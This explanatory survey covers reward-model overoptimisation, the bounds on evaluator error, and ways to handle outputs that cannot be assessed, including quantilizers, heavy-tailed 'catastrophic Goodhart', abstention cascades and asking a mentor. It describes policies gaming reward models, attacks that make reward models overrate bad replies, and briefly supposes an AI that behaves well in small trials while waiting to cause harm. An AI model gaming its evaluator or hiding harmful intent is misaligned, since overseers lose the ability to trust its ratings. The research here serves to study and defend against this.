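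The assumption most likely to fail in the reweighting bound is coverage, meaning that the reference policy already produced the new policy's outputs reasonably often.

### Limiting the weights

A developer can protect coverage by limiting the weights directly. Jessica Taylor proposed one way to do this in a paper on quantilizers, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced as an "error-tolerant framework for software agents". A quantilizer picks at random from the top-rated share q of the reference policy's outputs, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as common as it was under that policy.

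This cap bounds harms that the evaluator can't assess. If a harm averages c under the reference policy, it averages at most c/q under the quantilizer, because the weight w on each run is at most 1/q. Suppose one in 10,000 of the reference policy's runs smashes a vase. Picking from the top 10% then smashes a vase in at most one in 1,000 runs, even if the evaluator rates broken vases highly and nobody has thought to check for them.

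| Method | Largest weight | 1 + χ² | Reweighting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 8.3 | 0.57 |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.63 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.42 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 100 | 100 | 2.00 |

The cap applies separately to each pick the quantilizer makes. If the robot picks a whole run from the top 10%, no run becomes more than 10 times as common. But if it picks each of 20 movements from the top 10%, a particular run can become 10²⁰ times as common, which makes the guarantee useless.

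*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also raises the questions of where a trusted heap would come from and how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable risk. Lowering q increases the risk, but performance seems to improve until there is a failure, which may be sudden. Repeated optimisation makes this worse. If each quantilized policy becomes the reference policy for the next round, three rounds at q = 0.1 allow weights of 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the original reference policy fixed, but a developer who wants further improvement has a reason to replace it.

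Huang and colleagues propose a less abrupt limit. Their method ignores replies rated below a threshold and picks among the others with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. If the threshold is 0.4, a reply rated 0.9 gets five times the weight of an equally common one rated 0.5. Training with a KL penalty instead makes weights grow exponentially with the rating. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the ratio would be e⁴, or about 55.

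They show that best-of-n suffers from having a single setting. A larger n makes it likelier that the draw contains a good reply, but the possible loss from rating errors grows with √n. Even with the ideal n, the guarantee shrinks only with the two-thirds power of the RMS error. Cutting that error by a factor of 1,000 improves best-of-n's guarantee by a factor of 100, but improves their method's by the full 1,000. (If no reply's weight under the better policy is very large, best-of-n does about as well.)

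Their method has separate settings for caution and for the number of candidates, and drawing more candidates never lowers its performance below the guaranteed level. In a test on school maths problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's accuracy didn't fall. But the best setting for caution depends on the RMS error and on how well the reference policy covers good replies, and a developer may not know either of these.

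### Splitting off the cases outside the range

The reweighting bound makes no use of the evaluator's range. If a developer knows roughly where the range ends, a simpler bound is available. Let p be the share of the new policy's outputs that lie outside the range. Inside it, the average error is at most ε. Outside it, the error can be anything up to the width of the scale, B. Therefore

average error ≤ (1 − p)ε + pB.

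With ε = 0.05 and B = 1, the bound is 0.069 if p is 2% and 0.335 if p is 30%. Outputs outside the range account for 0.30 of the 0.335. Halving ε would lower that bound only to 0.32, while halving p would lower it to 0.19.

The formula needs a finite scale, but Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a layer that can output any number, so B has no natural value for them. A developer can clip the ratings to the range 0 to 1, as long as the reference judgements fit that scale too.

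Optimisation is most likely to change p. If 2% of the reference policy's replies lie outside the range, a sample of 16 contains at least one of them 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶). If the evaluator overrates these replies enough that they always win, 28% of the selected replies will lie outside the range. Selection can also raise ε, because it favours replies that the evaluator overrates, even within a familiar type. Estimates of p and ε should therefore come from the policy's current output.

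A developer might hope to measure p with a detector. Suppose the detector wrongly flags a share a of the outputs inside the range and misses a share m of those outside it. The share of outputs it flags is then

f = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a, so p = (f − a)/(1 − m − a).

The developer can observe f, and can estimate a by running the detector on outputs known to be inside the range. Estimating m requires a representative sample of outputs outside the range, which the developer lacks. The table assumes that the detector flags 10% of outputs, that a is 5%, and that people handle every flagged output.

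| Miss rate m | Share of all outputs outside the range | Share of unflagged outputs outside the range | Bound for unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 8% | 3% | 0.07 |
| 60% | 14% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 80% | 33% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The same 10% flag rate could come from an almost harmless policy or from one whose outputs all lie outside the evaluator's range. A miss rate of 60% is realistic, because the confidence-based image detectors tested earlier missed more than that at the same 5% false alarm rate. Training can also raise m without changing f, by moving the policy towards outputs that the detector misses.

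The developer can avoid estimating m by collecting reference judgements on a random sample of unflagged outputs. This doesn't work when nobody can judge the outputs.

### Searching through many candidates

Afrin and Shihab derive a bound for a panel of judges whose average rating decides which of K candidates wins. Leave aside any constant offset in the panel's ratings for a prompt, which inflates every candidate's rating equally and so doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the remaining error of the panel's average is sub-Gaussian with variance parameter v. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, and for any positive λ,

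largest error ≤ (1/λ) × log(e^(λe₁) + … + e^(λe_K)).

On average, the right-hand side is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. Choosing λ to minimize this gives a bound of √(2v log K) on how much the panel overrates the winner. The bound holds even if the candidates are not independent of one another.

Averaging the ratings of several judges lowers the bound, measured here in units of one judge's standard deviation. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average has an error variance of 0.6, as calculated earlier. If v is also 0.6, the bound for 100 candidates is √(2 × 0.6 × 4.605) = 2.35. The bound would be 3.03 for a single judge and 2.15 even for an unlimited number of judges, because their shared error leaves a variance of 0.5. If each judge has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, these bounds are 0.47, 0.61 and 0.43.

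The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log K but raises the five-judge bound only from 2.35 to 3.32. The bound for 100 candidates is also fairly tight if the errors are independent and normal, since the largest would average 1.94. The bound on how far the winner's quality falls below that of the best candidate in the draw is twice as large, because the panel may have underrated the best candidate as well as overrated the winner.

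Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches in which earlier ratings influence later candidates, provided that the next candidate's error, given the search's history, still averages zero and has the same variance parameter. Optimisation is very likely to break this condition. For example, once a policy has learned that flattery earns two undeserved points, its next flattering reply has an expected error of +2. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee doesn't cover policy training in which the condition fails.

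They also derived a version that replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a bounded scale and an estimate of the variance from labelled pairs of replies. On school maths problems, this version was valid but uninformative, because with 80 pairs the margin for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017. Reducing the margin to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

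### Heavy-tailed errors

The bounds that use KL or log K need large errors to be very rare. When they aren't, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average rating while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for any heavy-tailed distribution of ratings, meaning one where the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a.

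To construct the policy, pick a high threshold t and make outputs rated above t more common until they have a total probability of c/t. Leave their relative proportions alone, and do the same for the outputs below t. Since each of the chosen outputs has a rating above t, they add at least c to the average. If P(t) is their old probability, the KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/P(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises. With an exponential tail, log(1/P(t)) grows in proportion to t and the cost levels off. With a normal tail, log(1/P(t)) grows like t², so the cost keeps rising.

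For example, suppose the chance of a rating above t is 1/t³ for t of at least 1, and set c = 10. In each row below, the average rating rises by about 15.

| Threshold | Old probability | New probability | KL | 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

In the last row, the policy behaves as before except in one output in 100,000, which has an enormous rating. If that rating is due to error and the true values are light-tailed, the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited ratings and no gain in value "catastrophic Goodhart".

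The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the rating and the KL divergence, in which case the true value may still rise. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence fixed, because a policy that already has a high average rating can then raise that rating further by making its rare exploits more extreme, losing little except the quality of its ordinary replies.

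They produced the effect deliberately in a language model with a billion parameters. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Training adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later it mostly repeated the word, and its ratings passed a billion.

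Clipping ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 prevents this failure, because bounded ratings can't be heavy-tailed. But clipping can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would treat all gains above the upper limit as equal, and likewise all losses below the lower limit.

### Light tails and independence

When errors are light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small rise in the average rating. Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result for ratings that equal the true value plus an independent error. If the true value and the error are both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty towards zero raises the average true value without limit.

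Independence means that knowing an output's true value doesn't help predict its error. The earlier example with 1% unassessable candidates violates this. Its errors are light-tailed, because all its distributions are normal or mixtures of normals. But for the unassessable candidates, the rating is unrelated to the true value, so a better candidate tends to have a lower error. Among candidates with very high ratings, the average true value falls back to zero.

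Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the average error is zero at every true value. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The error is zero for true values outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with a variance of 4 for those inside it. As the required rating rises, the average true value approaches 1, not 0 as they say, because among the outputs with noisy ratings, those with a true value near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high rating. Their point still holds, since the average true value does not grow without limit.

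In the light-tailed case, independence is therefore the assumption that optimisation is most likely to break. A policy trained for high ratings can learn which features the evaluator overrates, and some of those features make replies worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is why Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation even though reward models appear to have light tails.

### The tails of actual reward models

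Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's ratings of 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to a normal curve, as were Starling's ratings of 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 2. Starling's ratings of random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also used an algorithm that edits a sequence token by token to raise Starling's rating. The highest-rated sequence it found scored 2.2377, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was −1339.70. They then considered a hypothetical policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama.

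The paper gives the gain in average rating as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but the left side equals 0.0190. Adding the two ratings instead gives the stated result, so Llama's average rating was probably −0.3329. The KL calculation has a similar sign error. The printed expression, 0.01 × (log 0.01 − 1339.70), is negative, which a KL divergence can't be. Adding 1339.70 instead gives the stated 13.35.

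Neither slip affects the conclusion. A gain of 0.02 or 0.03 is tiny for a KL of 13.35, which is about the KL of choosing the best of 1.7 million candidates. So this sequence doesn't provide the enormous ratings at low KL that the theorem requires. But the search covered only a small part of the possible sequences. It also measured ratings, not errors, though Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed ratings are strong evidence of light-tailed errors.

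The tails of the ratings may also become heavier under optimisation than they are on ordinary text. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to attack a reward model by feeding it tokens directly, whether or not they formed readable text. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the ratings grew heavier than a normal curve's. The ratings kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell.

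They propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalise large weights more heavily. The version of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²). In the last row of the heavy-tail table, it would be 18.4, while KL is only 0.0003. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average rating finite for heavy-tailed distributions where the chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/k)^θ) for some positive k and θ. A normal tail has θ = 2, and smaller values mean heavier tails.

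For the same distributions, best-of-n raises the rating at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies this bound by 1.4 for a normal tail and by 4 when θ is ½. Best-of-n avoids the worst case in the KL result because its weights can't exceed n.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues made ratings heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, so best-of-n would pick the same replies. Even so, the gold score collapsed in training with a KL penalty, while with Rényi penalties it usually rose and levelled off. However, they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a stronger penalty overall.

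## Choosing what to do with a case that cannot be assessed

When there is no useful bound on the evaluator's error, someone still has to decide what to do with the case. That decision depends largely on whether they can find out more first.

Suppose a system has to choose between two options. Option A is worth 0.6. Option B is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a person who can tell which will answer a question at a cost of 0.05. Without asking, the system should take A, because B is worth only 0.5 on average. If it asks first, it can take B when B is worth 1 and A otherwise, for an average of

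0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.75.

Suppose the evaluator has assessed B and correctly rated it 0. Asking would only confirm this and leave the system with 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it should take A without asking. A system that also records an unassessed B as 0 takes A in both situations, and when B is unassessed it misses the extra 0.15 it could have had by asking.

An answer is worth more if the same question will come up again. For a single choice, asking is worthwhile only if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.2. If the system faces ten such choices and B has the same value in all of them, one answer raises the expected total from 6 to 8, so asking is worthwhile as long as its drawbacks amount to less than 2.

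### Scoring it as the worst case

A policy in training may write millions of replies, far too many to ask a person about each one. One cautious rule is to give the lowest possible score to every reply the evaluator can't assess. Dai and colleagues built a training method that applies this rule to single tokens. They called a token unsupported if it was very improbable under the reward model's training data.

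Their method changes how training estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after adding token a to the text s. The standard estimate comes from applying this formula repeatedly until the values settle:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of Q over the policy's next tokens),

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Dai and colleagues keep the formula for supported tokens. For an unsupported token they set

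Q(s, a) = r_min / (1 − γ),

which is the total reward if every token from then on earned the lowest possible reward, r_min.

The values of supported tokens can still change, because they depend on what the policy writes next. Suppose the lowest value is 0, and after a certain opening the policy continues with supported text worth 0.8 in four cases out of five. In the fifth it writes unsupported text, which the reward model overrates at 1. Ignoring the discount, the standard formula gives the opening a value of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.84, and the cautious formula gives 0.64. Training then makes the unsupported text rarer, and once the policy never writes it, both formulas give 0.8. Dai and colleagues prove that the two formulas always agree on supported tokens once the policy writes no unsupported text. They also prove that an idealised version of the training keeps improving the policy until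 it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

In tests with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller proxies, the method reached the highest gold score with each proxy, and the score kept rising. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including a KL penalty and two methods that used four reward models. One of these took the lowest of the four ratings, and the other lowered a reply's rating when the models disagreed. With the KL penalty, overoptimisation began at distances from the starting policy where the new method was still improving. A likely reason is that the penalty treats all movement away from that policy alike, whether or not it leads to replies the reward model can assess.

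The rule also makes the policy lose every good reply that contains an unsupported token. It doesn't help when the reward model misjudges a supported reply, and it can't rank the options when none of them is supported. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for unfamiliar prompts, there may be no reply the reward model can assess.

### Keeping the status quo

In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley proposed a theory of choice for people who can't settle on a single probability. In this theory, a person has a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. If neither option passes this test, the two are incomparable, and the person keeps the status quo.

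Suppose we know only that option B has between a 30% and an 80% chance of being worth 1. The table gives the expected value of each choice at the two ends of that range.

| Choice | If the chance is 30% | If the chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Take B | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Ask, then choose | 0.67 | 0.87 |

A and B are incomparable, so a system should stay with whichever it already uses. A rule based on the worst end of the range would pick A in both cases. But asking beats both A and B throughout the range, so someone who refuses to name a probability, and would otherwise keep their current option, still has a good reason to ask.

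The status quo rule suits decisions about releasing a new version of a model. If the tests can't assess an update, the company can keep the current version, whose faults it has at least had time to discover. The rule also has a counterpart in training, where many methods compare each output's rating with the policy's average and make those rated above it more common. If an unassessable output is given the average rating, it doesn't change the policy.

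Somebody has to decide what counts as the status quo, though, and this isn't always obvious. If the robot is already swinging its arm towards the mug when it notices the vase, the status quo could be the arm's motion or its current position. Keeping the status quo can also be dangerous, for instance when a doctor can't compare two treatments and the patient is getting worse. And the rule may preserve a poor option for years just because it came first.

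### Passing the case to another judge

An evaluator can also decline to give a verdict. The classic rule for when to decline comes from C. K. Chow, who in the 1950s studied machines that read printed characters. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and having a person look costs $2, the machine should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, since at 80% the expected cost of an error is also $2. This assumes that the person is always right and that the machine's probabilities are accurate, but language-model judges tend to be overconfident.

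Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human verdicts to set the cutoff, which avoids the second assumption. A cheap model first compares a pair of replies. If its confidence is below its cutoff, the pair goes to a stronger model with its own cutoff. The system abstains if the strongest model's confidence is also too low.

To set a cutoff, they take a few hundred pairs that people have already judged. They start with a very strict cutoff and measure how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs that pass. They then calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, using a method that gives too low a limit at most 10% of the time. If the limit is within the target, they relax the cutoff a little and repeat. They keep the last cutoff before the first failure.

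For example, suppose the target is at most 20% disagreement. If 100 pairs pass and the judge disagrees with people on 15, the upper limit is about 21%, which is too high. If 300 pairs pass and the judge disagrees on 45, the rate is still 15% but the upper limit is 18%, which is low enough. Stopping at the first failure matters because someone who tried many cutoffs and kept the best would often pick one that looked good only by chance.

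The guarantee holds no matter how poor the confidence score is, but a poor score makes the system abstain more often. Jung and colleagues therefore use what they describe as simulating different annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot replies, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10. Replacing the preferences in the examples with random ones still cut the gap to 0.11, so most of the improvement on that set seems to come from something other than people's actual preferences.

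GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it had to judge every pair in a set of real chatbot conversations. With a target of 80% agreement, Jung and colleagues' cascade judged 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those. Two cheaper models gave 88% of its verdicts. With a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about as often as the method guarantees. Setting GPT-4's cutoff from the observed disagreement rate, without the safety margin, met the 85% target only 54% of the time.

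This guarantee covers the average over all the pairs the system judges, so the system may do much worse on a particular type of pair. It also concerns agreement with people's majority choice, which may be wrong. Someone still has to deal with the pairs the system doesn't judge. Those pairs were harder for people too: on average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the pairs the system judged. When people split because the standard is unsettled, asking one more person produces a verdict but doesn't settle the standard.

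The guarantee also requires the new pairs to come from the same source as the ones used to set the cutoff. Suppose the judge, when confident, disagrees with people on 15% of familiar pairs and 45% of pairs of a new type. If 2% of the confident verdicts used to set the cutoff were on the new type, the overall disagreement rate was 15.6%. If optimisation raises that share to 40%, the rate rises to 27%, above the 20% target, even though the judge and the cutoff have not changed.

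Jung and colleagues tested one change of source by setting the cutoffs on replies from some chatbots and then judging replies from others. The guarantee still held in more than 90% of the runs, but those chatbots had not been trained on this judge's verdicts. A policy trained on them would tend to find replies that the judge gets wrong with high confidence, and such replies never reach a better judge. Setting the cutoffs again on the policy's latest output would restore the guarantee for a while, but it would require a few hundred more human verdicts each time.

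### Asking for help before acting

A judge can wait for a second opinion, but a robot with its arm near a vase may have to act before anyone has looked. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees work by trying everything and learning from their mistakes, which makes them unsuitable for training a robotic surgeon, because some mistakes can't be undone.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that can ask a mentor what to do. They call any irreparable error a catastrophe, and the system's aim is to get through all T steps without one. The total risk has to stay small even as T grows, so a low average risk per step isn't enough. A system that is 99.9% safe on each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

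Their first result is discouraging. In the worst case, a system that asks on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. To do better, the system needs the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. It also needs advice to carry over between similar situations, an assumption they call local generalisation. If s and s′ are two situations, using the mentor's advice for s′ in s may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

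L × (distance between s and s′),

for some fixed number L. If L is 0.1, advice from a situation at a distance of 0.05 adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

The system then runs an ordinary learning algorithm, which proposes an action at each step. The system finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. As T grows, both the share of steps on which it asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor's shrink to zero.

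*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to systems that also have a task to perform. It compares the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is stricter than a common comparison that only measures whether the system does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. By the common standard, a car that has driven into a ditch is doing fine if nothing more can be done. Under the stricter one, the system's average shortfall per step still goes to zero, as does the rate at which it asks for help.

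The robot may take a very long time to reach that point. The theorem's limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one feature, and about 530,000 with ten. A realistic description of a kitchen has far more than ten features, so the robot could ask at nearly every step and stay within the limit.

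The mentor in these results is always available, answers before the system acts and never changes policy. The mentor may make mistakes, but the system is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor sees nothing wrong with smashing vases, the system may learn to smash them.

Local generalisation also seems doubtful for vases, since moving the robot's elbow by a centimetre can determine whether it breaks one. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar worry about spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would look alike but need different treatment. They answer that a good measure of similarity would put the two spots far apart. This preserves the assumption, but the measure must then contain much of the knowledge the robot lacked. The system needs only the distances between the current situation and earlier ones, not the method for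 computing them. However, the guarantee requires exact distances, and today's detectors are much less reliable than that.

### Acting cautiously without help

If no mentor is available, a system can sometimes stop. Plaut describes a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with software tools. One version of the prompt told the model to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. This raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. As Plaut points out, the improvement might come mostly from reminding the models about safety. Another language model gave the scores, so they may miss harms that neither model recognises.

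A system that always stops never learns whether stopping was necessary. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this problem mathematically. At each step, a system sees an input and either commits to its usual policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and gives no information about what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but may lose any amount.

Caution can't always succeed. Suppose a system faces 1,000 inputs, all very unlike anything in its training. Committing might earn 1 point every time or lose 999 points every time. A system that never commits gives up 1,000 points in the first case, and one that commits even once loses at least 999 in the second. It can't find out which case it is in without committing, so no strategy does well in both.

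The problem becomes manageable if some inputs are close to the familiar ones, the usual policy works on familiar inputs, and rewards change only gradually as inputs become stranger. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm marks out a region around the familiar inputs where a mistake can't do too much harm, and divides it into cells. In each cell it commits until it has good evidence that committing does harm. Outside the region it always abstains, even where committing might have worked. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed source, its average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks to zero over time. Like the results with a mentor, this result is of little practical use when inputs have many features.

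The algorithm also needs a way to abstain that is always safe. A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, but a car can't simply stop on a motorway, so its designers have to find a safe fallback, such as pulling over, before they can use this approach.

### Extending the evaluator's range

Developers can also make the evaluator able to assess a case, so that nobody has to ask about it again. The most direct way is to collect reference judgements on the new type of case, but this is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways.

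*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes reusing the original comparisons. As the policy changes, the method retrains the reward model and weights each old comparison by how much more or less likely its two replies have become under the current policy. If the preferred reply has become four times as likely and the rejected reply half as likely, the comparison's weight is 4 × ½ = 2. With enough data, the retrained model would be as accurate on the current policy's replies as a model of its kind can be.

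In the main test on summaries, a gold model rated the trained policy's summaries higher than the reference ones 62.9% of the time with ordinary training, 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two. The method also improved chatbots by a few percentage points.

It isn't clear how much of this comes from the weights. The method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the policy's most recent stage instead of its starting point. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary training reached 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The weights in the language experiments were also nearly equal. Raw weights vary so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. When they tried other powers, the results varied by as much as four points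 with no pattern, so a one-point difference between single runs means little.

Reweighting old comparisons can help when a reward model is too simple, like the formula that values an essay by its length. Giving more weight to the longest essays in the data would show that extra words are worth less in long essays. But even ideal weights cannot add information that the comparisons lack. If the counter was clear in every run, no weighting can show how bad it is to break a vase.

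Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, create new training cases by attacking the reward model. They train a policy to write replies that the target model rates above the average for the prompt and that a second reward model rates very low. They keep the replies on which the two models disagree unusually strongly and pair each with an ordinary reply, which they label as the better one. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

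The attacks exposed weaknesses in leading reward models. One model gave high ratings to replies that just repeated the prompt, another to long replies with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. People checked 50 attacks on each model and confirmed between 79% and 100% of them.

With the improved reward models, policies could train for two to three times as many steps before they started to exploit the ratings. The best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit is that developers have more time to stop training. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

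No person labels the new pairs. Bukharin and colleagues assume that a reply is bad if the second reward model rates it far lower than the first, and that replies unlike those in the training data are probably poor. Among the attacks, greater disagreement did go with lower quality (its correlation with the gold score was −0.70), but among ordinary replies the correlation was only −0.05. The method misses replies that both models overrate. And if the first model correctly rates an unusual reply highly while the second wrongly rates it far lower, the new reward model learns to reject good work. Having a person check the pairs before training would prevent many of these mistakes, and would be affordable with only about 1,000 pairs.

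### The cost of too much caution

A rule that gives the lowest score to anything new also rejects good outcomes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 or moving a vase to safety.

Wrongly rejecting a good outcome is easy to overlook. If a company accepts a bad outcome, somebody will probably complain, but nobody complains about a good one that never happened. Suppose accepting a bad outcome does nine times as much damage as rejecting a good one. Rejecting a type of outcome then makes sense unless more than 90% of its cases are good. If the company rejects all of these cases unseen, it will never find out whether 20% or 99% of them are good.

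The company can estimate what share of the cases it rejects are good by having people review a random sample of them. If all 30 cases in a sample turn out to be good, the true share is very likely above 90%, because a 90% share would produce that result only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The company can then start accepting that type of case. Reviewers can judge a proposed plan without anyone carrying it out, so the review needn't put any vases at risk.

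The score given when the evaluator abstains also matters. If the policy gets 0.5 for an abstention and its honest work on hard tasks usually scores 0.3, it can raise its score by making that work impossible to assess. If an abstention scores 0, the policy learns to stick to what is familiar. Passing the case to a better judge, if there is one, and training on that judge's verdict avoids both problems.

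### When there is nobody better to ask

Sometimes the only available judge is not much better than the evaluator. In the example at the start, the person always knew what option B was worth. If the answer is right only with probability a, and the system follows it, asking yields

0.5 × a + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25 + 0.5a.

For this to exceed the 0.6 from taking A, a must be above 0.7. An adviser who is right two times in three is therefore better than a coin toss but not accurate enough to justify asking. Someone also has to measure the adviser's accuracy, using questions whose answers are already known.

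If no adviser is good enough, the system may be able to try B and see what happens. Over ten rounds, A alone yields 6. Trying B once and then sticking with the better option yields 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7 on average. But if a bad B is worth −100 instead of 0, the risk in that one trial lowers the average total to about −42.

A smaller trial can still be worthwhile. If the system uses B for 1% of the work in the first round and A for the rest, that round yields about 0.1 on average, and the total comes to 7.3. This works only if the harm shrinks with the trial and the trial shows what would happen at full scale. A new medicine may meet both conditions, but an AI system secretly waiting for an opportunity to cause harm would meet neither, because it would behave well in a small trial and might need only one chance to do great damage.

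Worst-case scoring and keeping the status quo are still options when a case cannot be assessed, because neither requires anyone to judge it. Both mean giving up whatever good the case might have done. If people can delay the decision without much loss, they may later have the tools to judge the case, just as proof checkers let mathematicians accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 that they could not yet follow from beginning to end. An irreversible choice based on a meaningless rating would remove that chance.
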